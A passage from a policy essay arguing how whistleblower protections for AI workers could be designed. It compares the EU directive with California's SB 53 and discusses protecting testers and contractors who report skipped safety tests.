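The EU directive sets a better limit by shielding people from liability only for disclosures they reasonably believed were necessary to reveal the breach. A similar American rule could protect an engineer who told a reporter that her company had skipped testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, but not one who handed over the test questions and the model's answers. The directive's three-month wait looks too long for AI, since OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week. Many cases would therefore depend on the exception for imminent danger, and judges would have to decide how imminent an uncertain catastrophe must be to qualify.

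Legislators could also improve the official channels. Experts convened by Governor Newsom published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, three months before he signed SB 53. The report notes that companies can create serious risks without breaking any law, and suggests that legislators consider protecting people who report such risks in good faith. It also discusses whether to protect contractors and other third parties.

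SB 53 follows the suggestion about lawful risks for only some employees and no contractors. The law could protect everyone who tests a model, and let the attorney general act on what they report, without exposing secrets to competitors or attackers. An engineer who learned of a skipped test would then have less reason to call a newspaper.
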